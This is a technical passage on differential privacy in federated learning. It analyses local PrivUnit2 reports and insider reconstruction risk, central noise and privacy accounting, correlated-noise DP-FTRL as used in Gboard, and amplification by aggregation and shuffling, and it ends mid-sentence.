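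With d = 25,000, m = 1,000, and success defined as 80% precision and 80% recall, the lemma behind this advice limits a blind guess's chance of success to at most about e⁻¹¹⁸. At ε = 100, an insider's chance is still below one in 60 million, but at ε = 500 the lemma gives no guarantee. In their language experiment, Bhowmick and colleagues gave each simulated client 1,000 sentences and tried direction epsilons of 100, 500, 2,500 and 10,000. Only 100 is clearly a small multiple of 1,000.

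An attacker can reach lower precision and recall targets without seeing any report. Under the same prior, guessing the 4,000 most common words gives about 60% precision and 57% recall. The 2018 paper's simplified condition for protection, r · log(d/m) ≥ 2 · log(1/p) for precision p and recall r, is met here at 50% precision and 50% recall, even though this guess exceeds both. An operator who wants to rely on the guarantee should use the longer bounds in the lemma.

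### Confirming a candidate

The argument fails against an insider who already has a good guess. Suppose an employee has a copy of someone's messages and wants to know whether that person's phone trained on them. The employee runs the training program on the messages, starting from the model the server sent out that round, and gets a candidate update with direction u′. The employee then checks whether the inner product of u′ with the reported direction is at least γ.

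If the candidate is right, it passes whenever PrivUnit2 drew from the cap, which happens with probability p. If the candidate is unrelated, it passes only if its own cap happens to contain the report. For the MNIST network, the published settings give these rates:

| Direction epsilon ε₁ | True candidate passes | Unrelated candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% | less than 1 in 10²¹⁴ |
| 250 | 92.4% | less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁶ |
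| 100 | 73.1% | less than 1 in 10⁴² |
| 50 | 62.2% | less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

Lowering epsilon to 50 makes the test miss more often, but a candidate that passes is still almost certainly related to the truth. The test also separates similar candidates. At ε₁ = 500, a wrong candidate whose inner product with the true direction is 0.9 would pass less than once in a trillion tries.

The employee does not need all of the person's data. If the part they have produces an update whose inner product with the true update is only 0.2, they can lower the threshold from γ to 4/√d. At ε₁ = 500, the test then detects the overlap about 98% of the time and raises a false alarm for about one in 30,000 unrelated candidates. Different people's updates usually have some component in common, so the employee should test only the distinctive part of the candidate.

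Feng and colleagues, who adopt the 2018 threat model for their own mechanism, openly accept this limit. They point out that an attacker who infers membership must first come up with the true data and then use the report only to verify it. Their guarantee, like the original, assumes that attackers don't know that much.

### Attributes, predictable data and repeated reports

Many sensitive facts have only two possible values, such as whether someone has a particular illness. If both values are equally likely, a blind guess is right half the time, and multiplying 1/2 by e^ε gives a useful limit on an insider's accuracy only for ε below 0.69. The error bound for two candidates is tighter, but at ε = 10 it still allows accuracy above 99.99%. This is only an upper limit, and the insider also needs to know how the fact changes an update. If the fact moves the update in a known direction, the insider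 can treat that direction as a partial candidate and run the test above.

The guarantee is weaker for predictable data because ρ₀ is larger. Each time prior knowledge halves the range of possibilities, ρ₀ grows by 0.69. If the insider knows that the data is one of N equally likely items, a blind guess is right with probability 1/N, and the lemma gives protection only if ε is below log N. For a list of a billion possible messages, log N is about 21. Protection at ε = 500 would require a list of more than e^500 items, which is longer than anyone could compile.

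Photographs pose the same problem, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. The threshold of 1,485 dimensions is therefore optimistic for photographs.

Repeated participation increases ε. Ten reports with a local epsilon of 510 have a combined epsilon of 5,100, which raises the threshold at a = 0.7 from about 1,515 dimensions to about 15,150. Cyffers recounts that Apple advertised a privacy budget of 1 in its first deployment of differential privacy but allowed 16 per day, so the total passed any meaningful level within days.

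### When the assumption about insiders is plausible

Bhowmick and colleagues defend the large epsilon as protection against "oblivious" adversaries, their term for insiders who know little about the people whose reports they see. The defence is reasonable for a large phone deployment if the phones hold rich and varied data, each phone takes part once or a few times, and the operator stores nothing that would let an employee link reports from the same person. Someone who opens a random report then has no candidate to test, and the full bound applies to each report they try to reconstruct data from.

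The local layer's defence against insiders is much weaker where the operator holds other data about the same people. A company that also stores its users' photographs or messages gives some employees what they need to build candidates for a user's data. The defence also fails against an employee who targets an acquaintance, and in a consortium of hospitals where the same few clients report every round and the data follows standard forms. In these settings, access controls on the reports matter more than the local epsilon, because the operator is trusting insiders not to look.

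### Reconstruction theory since 2018

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study the same problem for released models in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Their attacker knows every training record except one, sees the model and tries to recover the missing record. Under ε-differential privacy, the attacker's success rate is at most κ · e^ε, where κ is the success rate of the best blind guess. This is the same expression as in the 2018 lemma, but the later definition averages over the mechanism's outputs, whereas the earlier one covers each output separately.

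This weaker requirement extends the theory to Gaussian noise. For a mechanism with zCDP parameter ρ below log(1/κ), Balle and colleagues bound the success rate by

exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √ρ)²).

If a blind guess succeeds one time in a million and ρ = 1, the attacker succeeds at most 0.06% of the time. If the attacker's prior is uniform over a ball in d dimensions, and ε or ρ grows more slowly than d, the chance of a good reconstruction shrinks exponentially in d.

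Another of their theorems works in the opposite direction, deriving differential privacy from protection against reconstruction. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the data to two candidates, one of them e^ε times as likely as the other. If, for every such pair, no attacker can reconstruct the data exactly more often than by always choosing the likelier candidate, the mechanism must satisfy ε-differential privacy. An operator who wants to protect people from well-informed insiders therefore needs a small local epsilon.

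*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) treats discrete data as a choice among many candidates. It uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can pick the right candidate from limited information, to compute how much noise is needed for a chosen level of protection.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) and Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, obtained sharper limits by returning to the two-candidate test. Kaissis and colleagues prove that an attacker's success rate cannot exceed the detection rate of the best possible test whose false-alarm rate is κ. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a quantity that one record can change by at most s, the limit after N rounds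 is

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − κ) − √N · s/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With κ at one in a million and s/σ = √2, which corresponds to ρ = 1, a single round allows a success rate of 0.04%. Ten rounds allow 39%.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same expression also covers attribute inference and re-identification. The paper applied it to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard conversion from ε allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over blind guessing, while the new bound allows at most 52. The gain also depends on how often a blind guess succeeds. At the same noise level, which again corresponds to ρ = 1, an attacker whose blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 times could succeed at most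 about 1% of the time.

These sharper bounds barely improve the guarantee for PrivUnit2. They help with Gaussian noise because a single (ε, δ) pair overstates its risk. The candidate test shows that PrivUnit2 leaks as much as its epsilon allows. At ε₁ = 500, the hypothesis-testing limit is at least 99.3% for any κ above that test's tiny false-alarm rate.

Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attaxonomy* that assuming an attacker who knows every record but one is often too pessimistic to be useful. They derive bounds for an attacker who knows only the population the records come from. These bounds can show stronger protection for released models, where other people's unknown records help to hide each person. They don't do so for a local report, which depends only on one client's data and the current model, so an insider can attack it equally well without knowing anyone else's data.

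### The dispute over large epsilons

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, reject large values of epsilon outright. They argue that the guarantee "becomes meaningless for large budgets" and that any remaining protection comes from the noise itself, so operators have to measure it by running attacks. This removes the main advantage of a formal guarantee, which is that it makes such measurements unnecessary. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes the inventors of differential privacy making similar points, including a warning that a large epsilon can allow "privacy theatre".

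Cyffers disagrees, arguing that the difficulty lies in judging privacy risk, which any method requires, and that a moderately large epsilon can still protect high-dimensional data from reconstruction. She cites the 2018 paper among the evidence that large values can work as a defence. She fears that rejecting them will push organisations towards methods with no guarantee.

The lemma counts against the strongest form of the objection because, even at ε = 500, it proves before anyone runs an attack that a stranger cannot recover data if enough of its dimensions are unpredictable. But the proof assumes a limit on what the insider already knows, and differential privacy became popular largely because it needs no such assumption. Someone has to estimate κ or ρ₀ for the real data and employees. This is the kind of case-by-case assessment that Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez say a privacy model should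 make unnecessary.

Their preferred alternative, a version of k-anonymity that caps the chance of linking a record to a person at 1/k, wouldn't provide the missing protection. It usually works by grouping similar records before release, so somebody must first see those records together, which the local layer is meant to prevent.

When every available algorithm has a high epsilon, Cyffers recommends using differential privacy anyway, without claiming a full privacy guarantee. An operator who follows this advice would describe the local layer as protection against reconstruction by strangers. Anyone checking that claim would need to know the epsilon of each report, the number of reports per person, the minimum amount of data behind each report, and the kind of reconstruction the operator means to prevent.

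## Adding the central guarantee when reports are combined

The central layer protects people against outsiders, including those who already know a lot about them. The server limits how much any one report can change a round's sum, then adds enough Gaussian noise to hide a change of that size.

### One layered round

Bhowmick and colleagues extend the basic training round as follows:

1. The server samples a cohort. Each of the N available phones joins with probability q, independently of the others, so the expected cohort size is qN.
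2. Each phone in the cohort trains the current model θ on its own data and divides the change by the learning rate η, a number that sets the size of training steps. It randomises the result with PrivUnit2 and ScalarDP and sends the report Δ̂ᵢ.
3. The server clips the reports. It shrinks any report longer than the clip bound R to length R, without changing its direction.
4. The server adds up the clipped reports and adds a random vector Z, whose d entries are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ.
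5. It multiplies the noisy sum by η/(qN) and adds the result to the model, which the next cohort receives.

Written as a formula (the 2018 paper has ρ in place of R), the update is

θ_new = θ + η/(qN) · (Σᵢ clip(Δ̂ᵢ) + Z), with clip(v) = min(1, R/‖v‖) · v.

Adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most R, whatever data that client holds. The strength of the protection in each round therefore depends on the noise multiplier, z = σ/R. For a client that is certain to be in the cohort, one round satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1/(2z²).

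The server's part of this procedure comes from earlier work at Google. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, clipped each training example's gradient and added noise to the sum. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, did the same with each user's whole update, which gives user-level privacy. *DP-LAC* (2026) still calls this method, DP-FedAvg, the de facto standard for private federated learning.

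The server divides by the expected cohort size because dividing by the actual size would let a client change the divisor as well as the sum. If the server divided by the actual size, the best bound McMahan and colleagues could prove on one client's influence would be at least twice as large, so the server would need at least twice the noise.

### Choosing the clip bound

A low clip bound R shortens many updates and biases the average towards clients whose updates are small, while a high bound requires more noise because σ = zR. McMahan and colleagues treat the bound as a setting to tune by experiment.

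Google has trained language models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, using ordinary updates that the phones do not randomise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, tried a method that adjusts the bound on update length during training. Each phone also reports whether its update was shorter than the current bound, and the server uses a noisy count of the answers to move the bound towards the median length. A fixed bound worked as well or slightly better, and a German model trained with the adaptive bound made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The team used the adaptive method mainly to find a suitable value, such as 5 for British English, then kept the bound fixed at that value.

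In Gboard, the phones do the clipping. A phone that failed to clip would weaken its own protection but not that of other phones, so Xu and colleagues limit their guarantee to phones that follow the protocol.

### Sampling and the privacy accountant

Random sampling strengthens the central guarantee because an observer of the model does not know whether a given person took part in a round. Let P₁ be the distribution of the round's output if the person is in the cohort, and P₀ the distribution if they are not. The person joins with probability q, so the output follows the mixture (1 − q)·P₀ + q·P₁. If P₁ gives any set of outputs at most e^ε times the probability that P₀ gives it, the mixture gives it at most

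1 + q·(e^ε − 1)

times that probability. With ε = 1 and q = 0.002, this factor is 1.0034, so sampling reduces the round's epsilon from 1 to about 0.0034. Gaussian noise also requires a δ, but the benefit arises in the same way.

The server then has to add up the losses from all T rounds. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant for this purpose. It works with the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more probable an output is with a person's data than without it. The loss varies with the random noise, and the accountant tracks its distribution in three steps:

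1. For each of many values of λ, it bounds the logarithm of the average of exp(λ · loss) in one round.
2. It adds these bounds over the rounds, giving a total A(λ).
3. By Markov's inequality, the loss exceeds ε with probability at most exp(A(λ) − λε). The accountant chooses the λ that makes this smallest and reports the result as δ.

In an example from Abadi and colleagues, with q = 1%, z = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accountant gives ε = 1.26. The best general composition theorem available at the time gave ε = 9.34 for the same training.

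McMahan and colleagues calculated how epsilon grows for different populations and cohorts. These are their values for z = 1, with δ slightly below one over the population size:

| Population | Expected cohort | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

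A larger population barely changes the cost of the first round, but it allows many more rounds at little extra cost.

### The noise condition in the 2018 paper

Bhowmick and colleagues give a formula for the amount of central noise. If ε is the total privacy loss over T rounds, measured by Rényi differential privacy of order 2, the server needs roughly

σ² ≥ R² / log(1 + ε(1 − q)/(Tq²)) ≈ Tq²R²/ε.

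In the short form on the right, doubling the number of rounds doubles the variance, and halving the sampling rate divides it by four. That form holds only when Tq² is large compared with ε. Abadi and colleagues' noise formula has a similar restriction.

This ε is also not the central epsilon that an operator would publish. For the MNIST experiment, the stated central guarantee is ε = 1.9 with δ = 10⁻⁹, after 100 rounds with a population of 10 million, R = 100 and σ = 0.005. Here σ appears to be the noise on the average. With a noise multiplier of z = 1 and an expected cohort of 20,000, that noise is 100/20,000 = 0.005, and the accountant gives ε = 1.9. If σ were the noise on the sum, the noise multiplier would be only 0.00005, and the models would have almost no central protection. Reading σ as the noise on the average also reproduces the paper's figure for CIFAR-10, another image dataset,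 where R = 30, σ = 0.002 and 200 rounds imply a cohort of 15,000 and ε = 1.76.

Putting 1.9 into the short formula for the MNIST settings gives a noise multiplier of 0.015, about 70 times too small. Implementers should run a privacy accountant and use the formula only to see how the noise scales.

The MNIST experiment simulated 200 clients per round, but its privacy calculation assumed 20,000. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge the difference and cite McMahan and colleagues' finding that larger cohorts hardly affect accuracy. The central epsilon of 1.9 therefore applies to a hypothetical deployment with 20,000 phones per round.

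### Why production systems moved to correlated noise

The accountant's result requires every phone to have the same known chance of joining each round, but operators of phone networks cannot arrange this because the set of available phones changes with the time of day. Xu and colleagues explain that, for this reason, an earlier Gboard deployment that used DP-FedAvg could not claim a formal guarantee. Researchers have proposed letting phones decide at random whether to participate, but the phones might then need to keep track of the server's rounds while they are available.

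*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), a method that doesn't need random sampling. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order in which clients take part.

The model after t rounds depends on the total of all the updates so far. If the server adds independent noise each round, the noise in that total keeps growing. DP-FTRL instead correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

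Suppose the server draws two independent noise values, z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, and uses them over two rounds. If it adds independent noise, z₁ in the first round and z₂ in the second, the noise in the total has variance 2. If it adds correlated noise instead, z₁ in the first round and z₂ − z₁/2 in the second, the noise in the total is z₁/2 + z₂, which has variance 1.25.

The cancellation weakens privacy, because an observer can combine the two outputs to learn more about someone who took part in the first round. Restoring the original guarantee requires multiplying all the noise variances by 1.25. The final total then has variance 1.56, still less than 2, while the first round's noise variance rises from 1 to 1.25.

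Kairouz and colleagues arrange the cancellation with a binary tree. Its leaves are the sums from single rounds, and each higher node is the sum of the two nodes below it. The server adds independent noise to every node and builds each running total from as few nodes as possible. With 1,024 rounds, one participation affects 11 nodes, so the noise on each node must have 11 times the variance that a single round would need. The total after 1,023 rounds combines only 10 nodes, so its noise variance is 110 times that of a single round. Adding independent noise to each round instead would make it 1,023 times at the same privacy level, so the tree makes the standard deviation about three times smaller.

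Newer versions choose the correlations by matrix factorisation, which Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*. Let the rows of G be the update sums from each round, and let A be the matrix that turns them into running totals. The server writes A as a product BC and adds the noise C⁻¹Z to G, where Z contains independent Gaussian values. The released totals are then

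A(G + C⁻¹Z) = AG + BZ.

C determines how far one client's participation can change what an observer sees, and B determines how much noise reaches the totals. Before training, the operator looks for the pair that gives the least noise for the chosen privacy level. Noise is independent in the special case where C is the identity matrix. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) proves that correlated noise can improve on independent noise.

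Correlated noise doesn't always beat sampling. Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL, which uses correlated noise, always outperformed the older method when that method gained nothing from sampling. When sampling worked as the theory requires, DP-FTRL was better only at larger epsilons. The practical reason to use DP-FTRL is that its guarantee holds on real phone networks.

According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google deployed its first DP-FTRL model, for Spanish next-word prediction, in February 2022 with a zCDP of 0.81. A year later, Google used the method for English, French, German, Russian and several other languages. Daly and colleagues report that Google now uses the matrix version of DP-FTRL.

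### Limits on participation

DP-FTRL replaces random sampling with a cap on how often each phone takes part and a minimum number of rounds before it can return. Gboard enforces these limits with a timer on the phone. For the Spanish model, Xu and colleagues raised the waiting time from 24 to 144 hours. This increased the smallest gap between two participations from 313 rounds to 526, limited each phone to at most three participations in 1,900 rounds, and reduced the zCDP parameter from 0.81 to 0.35.

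The population size limits the gap between one phone's contributions. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, the gap cannot exceed 153 rounds, because by then almost every phone has taken part. An operator constrained by this limit can train for fewer rounds, add more noise or accept a weaker guarantee.

Without the benefit of sampling, each round also needs more noise. Gboard models use z = 7 with cohorts of 6,500 phones. The large cohort makes this tolerable because the noise in the average is zR/n for a cohort of n. On several language tasks, Xu and colleagues got similar final accuracy from 500 phones with z = 0.54 and from 6,500 phones with z = 7, which have nearly the same z/n.

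Gboard's method doesn't include the 2018 kind of local privacy layer, but an operator could add one. DP-FTRL needs only vectors of bounded norm, so it can use clipped PrivUnit2 reports. The difficulty is that PrivUnit2 reports have large norms before clipping.

### Long reports need more central noise

In the MNIST example at ε₁ = 500, PrivUnit2 turns an update of length 1 into a report of length 58. To avoid clipping this report, the server must raise R from 1 to 58, which increases the central noise by the same factor. At ε₁ = 50, the factor is 302.

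To compare the two kinds of noise, suppose that n clients send reports of length R and the clip bound is also R:

1. Nearly all of each report is independent noise, so the summed local noise has a length of about R·√n.
2. The central noise has standard deviation zR in each of d coordinates, so its length is about zR·√d.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives z·√(d/n).

The report length cancels, so changing the local epsilon does not change the ratio. With z = 1, central noise exceeds local noise whenever the model has more parameters than the cohort has clients. The table gives the length of the noise in the averaged update for the MNIST network, which has 3.27 million parameters, at ε₁ = 500 and z = 1. The true updates all have length 1.

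| Clients per round | Local noise | Central noise with the local layer | Central noise without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.1 | 525 | 9.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.41 | 5.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 million | 0.058 | 0.10 | 0.0018 |
| 3.27 million | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.0006 |

With 20,000 clients, the local noise alone is smaller than the signal, but the central noise needed to cover such long reports is about 13 times as large as the local noise. For Gboard's models, which have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, this ratio would be about 135 to 220 at z = 7 and n = 6,500, although correlated noise would later cancel part of the central noise.

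Lowering the clip bound R doesn't solve the problem, because once R is below the length of every report, reducing it further shrinks the signal and the central noise equally. Clipping also biases the randomised reports. The MNIST experiment used R = 100, so the server clipped any report whose ScalarDP length was above 1.7 at ε₁ = 500, or above 0.33 at ε₁ = 50. ScalarDP lengths never go much above 5 in that experiment, so at ε₁ = 500 a bound of about 290 would have avoided all clipping but nearly tripled the central noise.

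Training fewer parameters helps more. A PrivUnit2 report has a length of about √(d/(2ε₁)), which makes the central noise on the average about

z·d/(n·√(2ε₁)).

The central noise grows in proportion to d, rather than √d as it would without the local layer. Halving the number of trained parameters therefore halves the central noise. Raising the local epsilon, ε₁, is less effective because it must increase fourfold to halve the noise.

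### Whether central noise is negligible

Bhowmick and colleagues leave the central noise out of their mathematical analysis of accuracy because it is "asymptotically negligible". This is true for a model of fixed size as the cohort size n grows. The local noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the central noise in proportion to 1/n, so the local noise eventually dominates. The population must grow too, or the sampling rate would rise and the server would need a larger z.

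The local and central noise are equal at a cohort of about z²·d. For the MNIST network, that is 3.27 million phones in every round, hundreds of times more than the 5,000 at the upper end of typical cohorts, so the central noise is larger at realistic cohort sizes.

The central and local noise look similar in size in the MNIST experiment because it combined the central noise for 20,000 clients with the local noise of only 200. The central noise had a length of 0.005·√d, or about 9. Each report was at most 100 long, so the average of 200 reports had local noise of up to about 7. With the 20,000 clients assumed in the privacy calculation, the local noise would have been at most 0.7.

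### What the central guarantee depends on

The central guarantee holds only if three conditions are met.

First, the server must draw the noise unpredictably, add it and keep it secret. Someone who knows Z can subtract it from the model's change and recover the exact sum. The server must also release each round's result only once. If it fails and repeats a round with fresh noise, anyone who sees both versions can average them and remove some of the noise. Daly and colleagues note that phone owners had no way to check what the server ran in Google's earlier system.

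The central guarantee requires that nobody see the exact sum or the reports behind it. Xu and colleagues' software reduces the risk of exposure by using the updates only briefly and not storing totals without noise, but their guarantee still assumes that the server follows the procedure.

The third condition is that the cohort stays secret, which is needed only when the accounting relies on random sampling. Suppose someone knows that a person took part in one particular round with z = 1. The privacy loss for that round is 0.5 in zCDP, which converts to an epsilon of about 6.9 at δ = 10⁻⁹. That is a far weaker guarantee than the epsilon of 1.9 that the accountant computes for all 100 rounds of the MNIST example. With five known participations, epsilon rises to about 17.

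An insider may be able to defeat all three conditions by reading the reports, adding them up, recording the noise and looking up which phones connected. Even in Google's newer system, the operator can see which encrypted uploads enter each round, so Daly and colleagues claim no benefit from sampling. An outsider who obtains the model normally has none of this information, though someone who monitors a phone's network connection might learn when it took part.

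The models themselves can also reveal who was in a cohort. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022) studied record-level privacy for clients that take part at random in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*. When clients hold large datasets, an observer may be able to identify the participants with high confidence, because noise that hides one record may not hide the combined effect of all a client's records. This matters more for hospitals with record-level guarantees than for phones in a system where the server clips each phone's whole update.

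When the conditions hold, the central guarantee depends much less on what the attacker knows than the local layer's protection against reconstruction does. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training procedure, reads every parameter and controls all the training data except one person's record. The guarantee still has gaps in practice. Xu and colleagues protect each device, so someone with two phones gets weaker protection, and their privacy accounting leaves out the modest amount of training they used to choose settings.

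In the basic two-layer design, the guarantees apply to each observer as follows:

| Observer | Local guarantee | Central guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Insider who reads individual reports | Holds, but the epsilons of a person's reports add up | Does not hold |
| Insider who sees only the exact sums | Holds | Does not hold |
| Hacker who controls the server | Holds if the phones still run the correct randomiser | Does not hold |
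| Client that receives models during training | Holds | Holds if the server meets the conditions and the client does not know who else took part |
| Outsider with the final model | Holds, but adds little | Holds if the server meets the conditions |

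## When the local noise also supplies the central guarantee

In the two-layer design, the server adds noise to reports that the clients have already made noisy. When a model has more parameters than the cohort has clients, this second noise causes most of the loss in accuracy. But the clients' noise remains when the server sums the reports, and outsiders see only results computed from that sum. If the remaining noise is enough to hide any one person, the server doesn't need to add more.

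### Gaussian noise adds up

Suppose 10,000 clients each clip their update to length 1 and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every coordinate. The server adds up the reports and adds nothing. The variances of independent noises add, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation 0.05 · √10,000 = 5. One client's update changes the sum by at most 1, and the formula ρ = s²/(2σ²) gives the zCDP of one round:

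- Local: 1/(2 · 0.05²) = 200.
- Central: 1/(2 · 5²) = 0.02.

The central ρ is the local ρ divided by the number of clients. Both values are based on comparing a client's update with a contribution of zero. The local definition requires comparing any two updates, which can be 2 apart. Under that stricter comparison, the local ρ is 800 and the central ρ is 0.08.

*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, works through nearly the same case and obtains a central ε of 1 at δ = 10⁻⁸ with a standard deviation of 5.1 in the sum. At the same δ, a single report in the example above has a local ε of about 310, or about 1,020 on the stricter comparison. The same noise therefore gives outsiders a strong guarantee and insiders roughly the kind of guarantee that Bhowmick and colleagues had in mind.

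This arrangement also removes a weakness of server-added noise, which an insider can record and subtract. Nobody at the operator knows the total noise, so the central guarantee holds against an employee who sees only the exact sums, but not against one who can read individual reports, which encryption can prevent.

### Dropouts, dishonest clients and repeated rounds

The central guarantee now depends on how many clients add their noise. The table keeps the local noise at 0.05 and converts ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ with the standard formula, which is slightly looser than the numerical method Talwar and colleagues use.

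| Clients that add noise | Standard deviation of the sum's noise | Central ρ | Central ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 1 | 10.1 |

Phones often lose their connection or stop charging during a round. Talwar and colleagues therefore fix a minimum cohort size B, set each client's noise variance to 1/B of the total needed, and release the sum only after at least B reports have arrived. Any reports beyond B raise the noise above the required total.

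Dishonest clients are harder to deal with because a report without noise still counts towards the minimum. Clients that share their noise values with an attacker add no protection either, since the attacker can subtract them. B must therefore include only honest clients. An operator that filled a cohort with fake phones could remove all the noise except that of one real phone, leaving its owner with only the local guarantee. The server may still send out any model, because the noise doesn't depend on the model.

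Over many rounds, the central guarantee depends on whether an observer knows who took part. Talwar and colleagues consider 2,500 rounds, each with total noise of 5.1, in which each client joins with probability 2%. The central ε is 0.8 if the participants stay secret. It is about 8.3 if an observer knows them, since a client joins about 50 rounds. It would exceed 100 if every client joined every round. If an insider can link a client's reports, 50 reports with local noise of 0.05 each have a combined ρ of 10,000, whether or not the observer knows who took part.

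### Shuffling and the clones argument

Another approach lets the server see every report but not who sent it. A shuffler, run separately from the server, removes the senders' identities and forwards the reports in random order. The server can compute the sum from the shuffled reports, so any privacy guarantee for those reports also covers the sum and the model by post-processing.

Erlingsson and colleagues proved in 2019 that shuffling strengthens the guarantee of any purely private local mechanism. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, found a simpler proof and a much better bound. Write ε₀ for the local epsilon, and suppose an observer wants to know whether one client's data is x or x′:

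1. Local privacy means that any other client sends any given report with at least e^(−ε₀) times the probability that a client with data x would. The same holds for x′.
2. Each other client therefore behaves as if it first made a random choice. With probability e^(−ε₀)/2 it reports exactly as though its data were x, with the same probability as though it were x′, and otherwise in some other way. Reports of the first two kinds are clones.
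3. Among n reports, there are about n·e^(−ε₀) clones, divided at random between x and x′.
4. Even if the observer could pick out every clone, they would see only two counts, one of which includes the target. If there are C clones, chance alone shifts each count by about √C/2, which hides the one extra report.

With ε₀ = 4 and 10,000 clients, there are about 183 clones, so each count is around 92 and varies by about 7. According to Talwar and colleagues, the central ε here is 0.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

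The general bound of Feldman and colleagues is

ε ≤ log(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8·√(e^ε₀ · log(4/δ)/n) + 8·e^ε₀/n)),

provided that ε₀ ≤ log(n/(16 · log(2/δ))). For ε₀ above 1, the central epsilon is of order e^(ε₀/2)/√n, compared with e^(3ε₀)/√n in the 2019 result. At ε₀ = 10, this replaces a factor of about 10¹³ with one of about 150. The proof also allows each client's mechanism to depend on earlier reports, as it does when clients train in sequence on a changing model.

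### Where amplification stops

For ten million clients and δ = 10⁻⁹, log(2/δ) is 21.4. The local epsilon can be at most log(10,000,000/343), or about 10.3. At that limit, the bound gives a central epsilon of 1.1. The n in the formula counts the reports shuffled together, so this example needs ten million clients in one round.

Later work moved the limit slightly. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, tightened the numerical bounds in all settings. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) gives a sharper formula that holds up to log(n/(8 · log(2/δ)) − 1) and counts no amplification beyond that point. The table shows both limits at δ = 10⁻⁹.

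| Reports shuffled together | Highest ε₀, 2020 formula | Highest ε₀, sharper formula | ε₀ at which amplification vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 million | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| 10 million | 10.3 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| 1 billion | 14.9 | 15.6 | 17.0 |

The last column comes from exact calculations by Feldman and colleagues for binary randomised response. They found that the central epsilon jumps to the full local value near log(1/δ) = n·e^(−ε₀)/2. The right-hand side is the expected number of clones of each kind. When it falls below log(1/δ), the chance that one kind has no clones exceeds δ, so the guarantee has to cover that case.

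A local epsilon of 500 is far outside this range. Ten million reports would contain about 10⁻²¹⁰ clones on average, and the 2020 formula would need more than 10²¹⁹ reports. This isn't just a weakness of the proof, because an observer can run the candidate test from the discussion of insiders on every PrivUnit2 report in the shuffled pile and find the right one without the sender's name. At ε₁ = 500, the right report nearly always passes, and the chance that any of ten million unrelated reports passes is below 10⁻²⁰⁷. Even at ε₁ = 50, that chance is below 10⁻¹³.

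The same test is much less effective on a sum. With 10,000 PrivUnit2 reports at ε₁ = 500 and the MNIST network, the person's update contributes 1 along the candidate direction, while the noise from the other reports has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The sum may therefore hide people quite well, but the failure of one test doesn't guarantee privacy, and neither does the general shuffling bound.

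### Bounds for particular mechanisms

The general bounds have to cover the worst mechanism with a given local epsilon. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (Takagi and Liew, 2026) argues that epsilon alone is too coarse a measure of how well reports blend together. At the same epsilon, randomised response gains more from shuffling when there are more possible answers. Gaussian noise has no finite pure epsilon, so the standard bounds don't apply to it, although sufficiently noisy Gaussian reports do blend together.

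Takagi and Liew replace epsilon with a "shuffle index" χ, which they calculate from the mechanism. When the number of reports n is large and the central guarantee is strong, the central epsilon is roughly √(log n/n)/χ, so a larger index means a stronger guarantee. They also give an algorithm that computes guarantees for a finite number of reports. Their analysis covers Gaussian noise as well as mechanisms that satisfy pure differential privacy.

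Their later paper, *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation*, designs a mechanism around this index. With probability γ a client sends pure Gaussian noise, and otherwise it sends its update plus the same noise. For noise of standard deviation σ, the index that determines the guarantee satisfies
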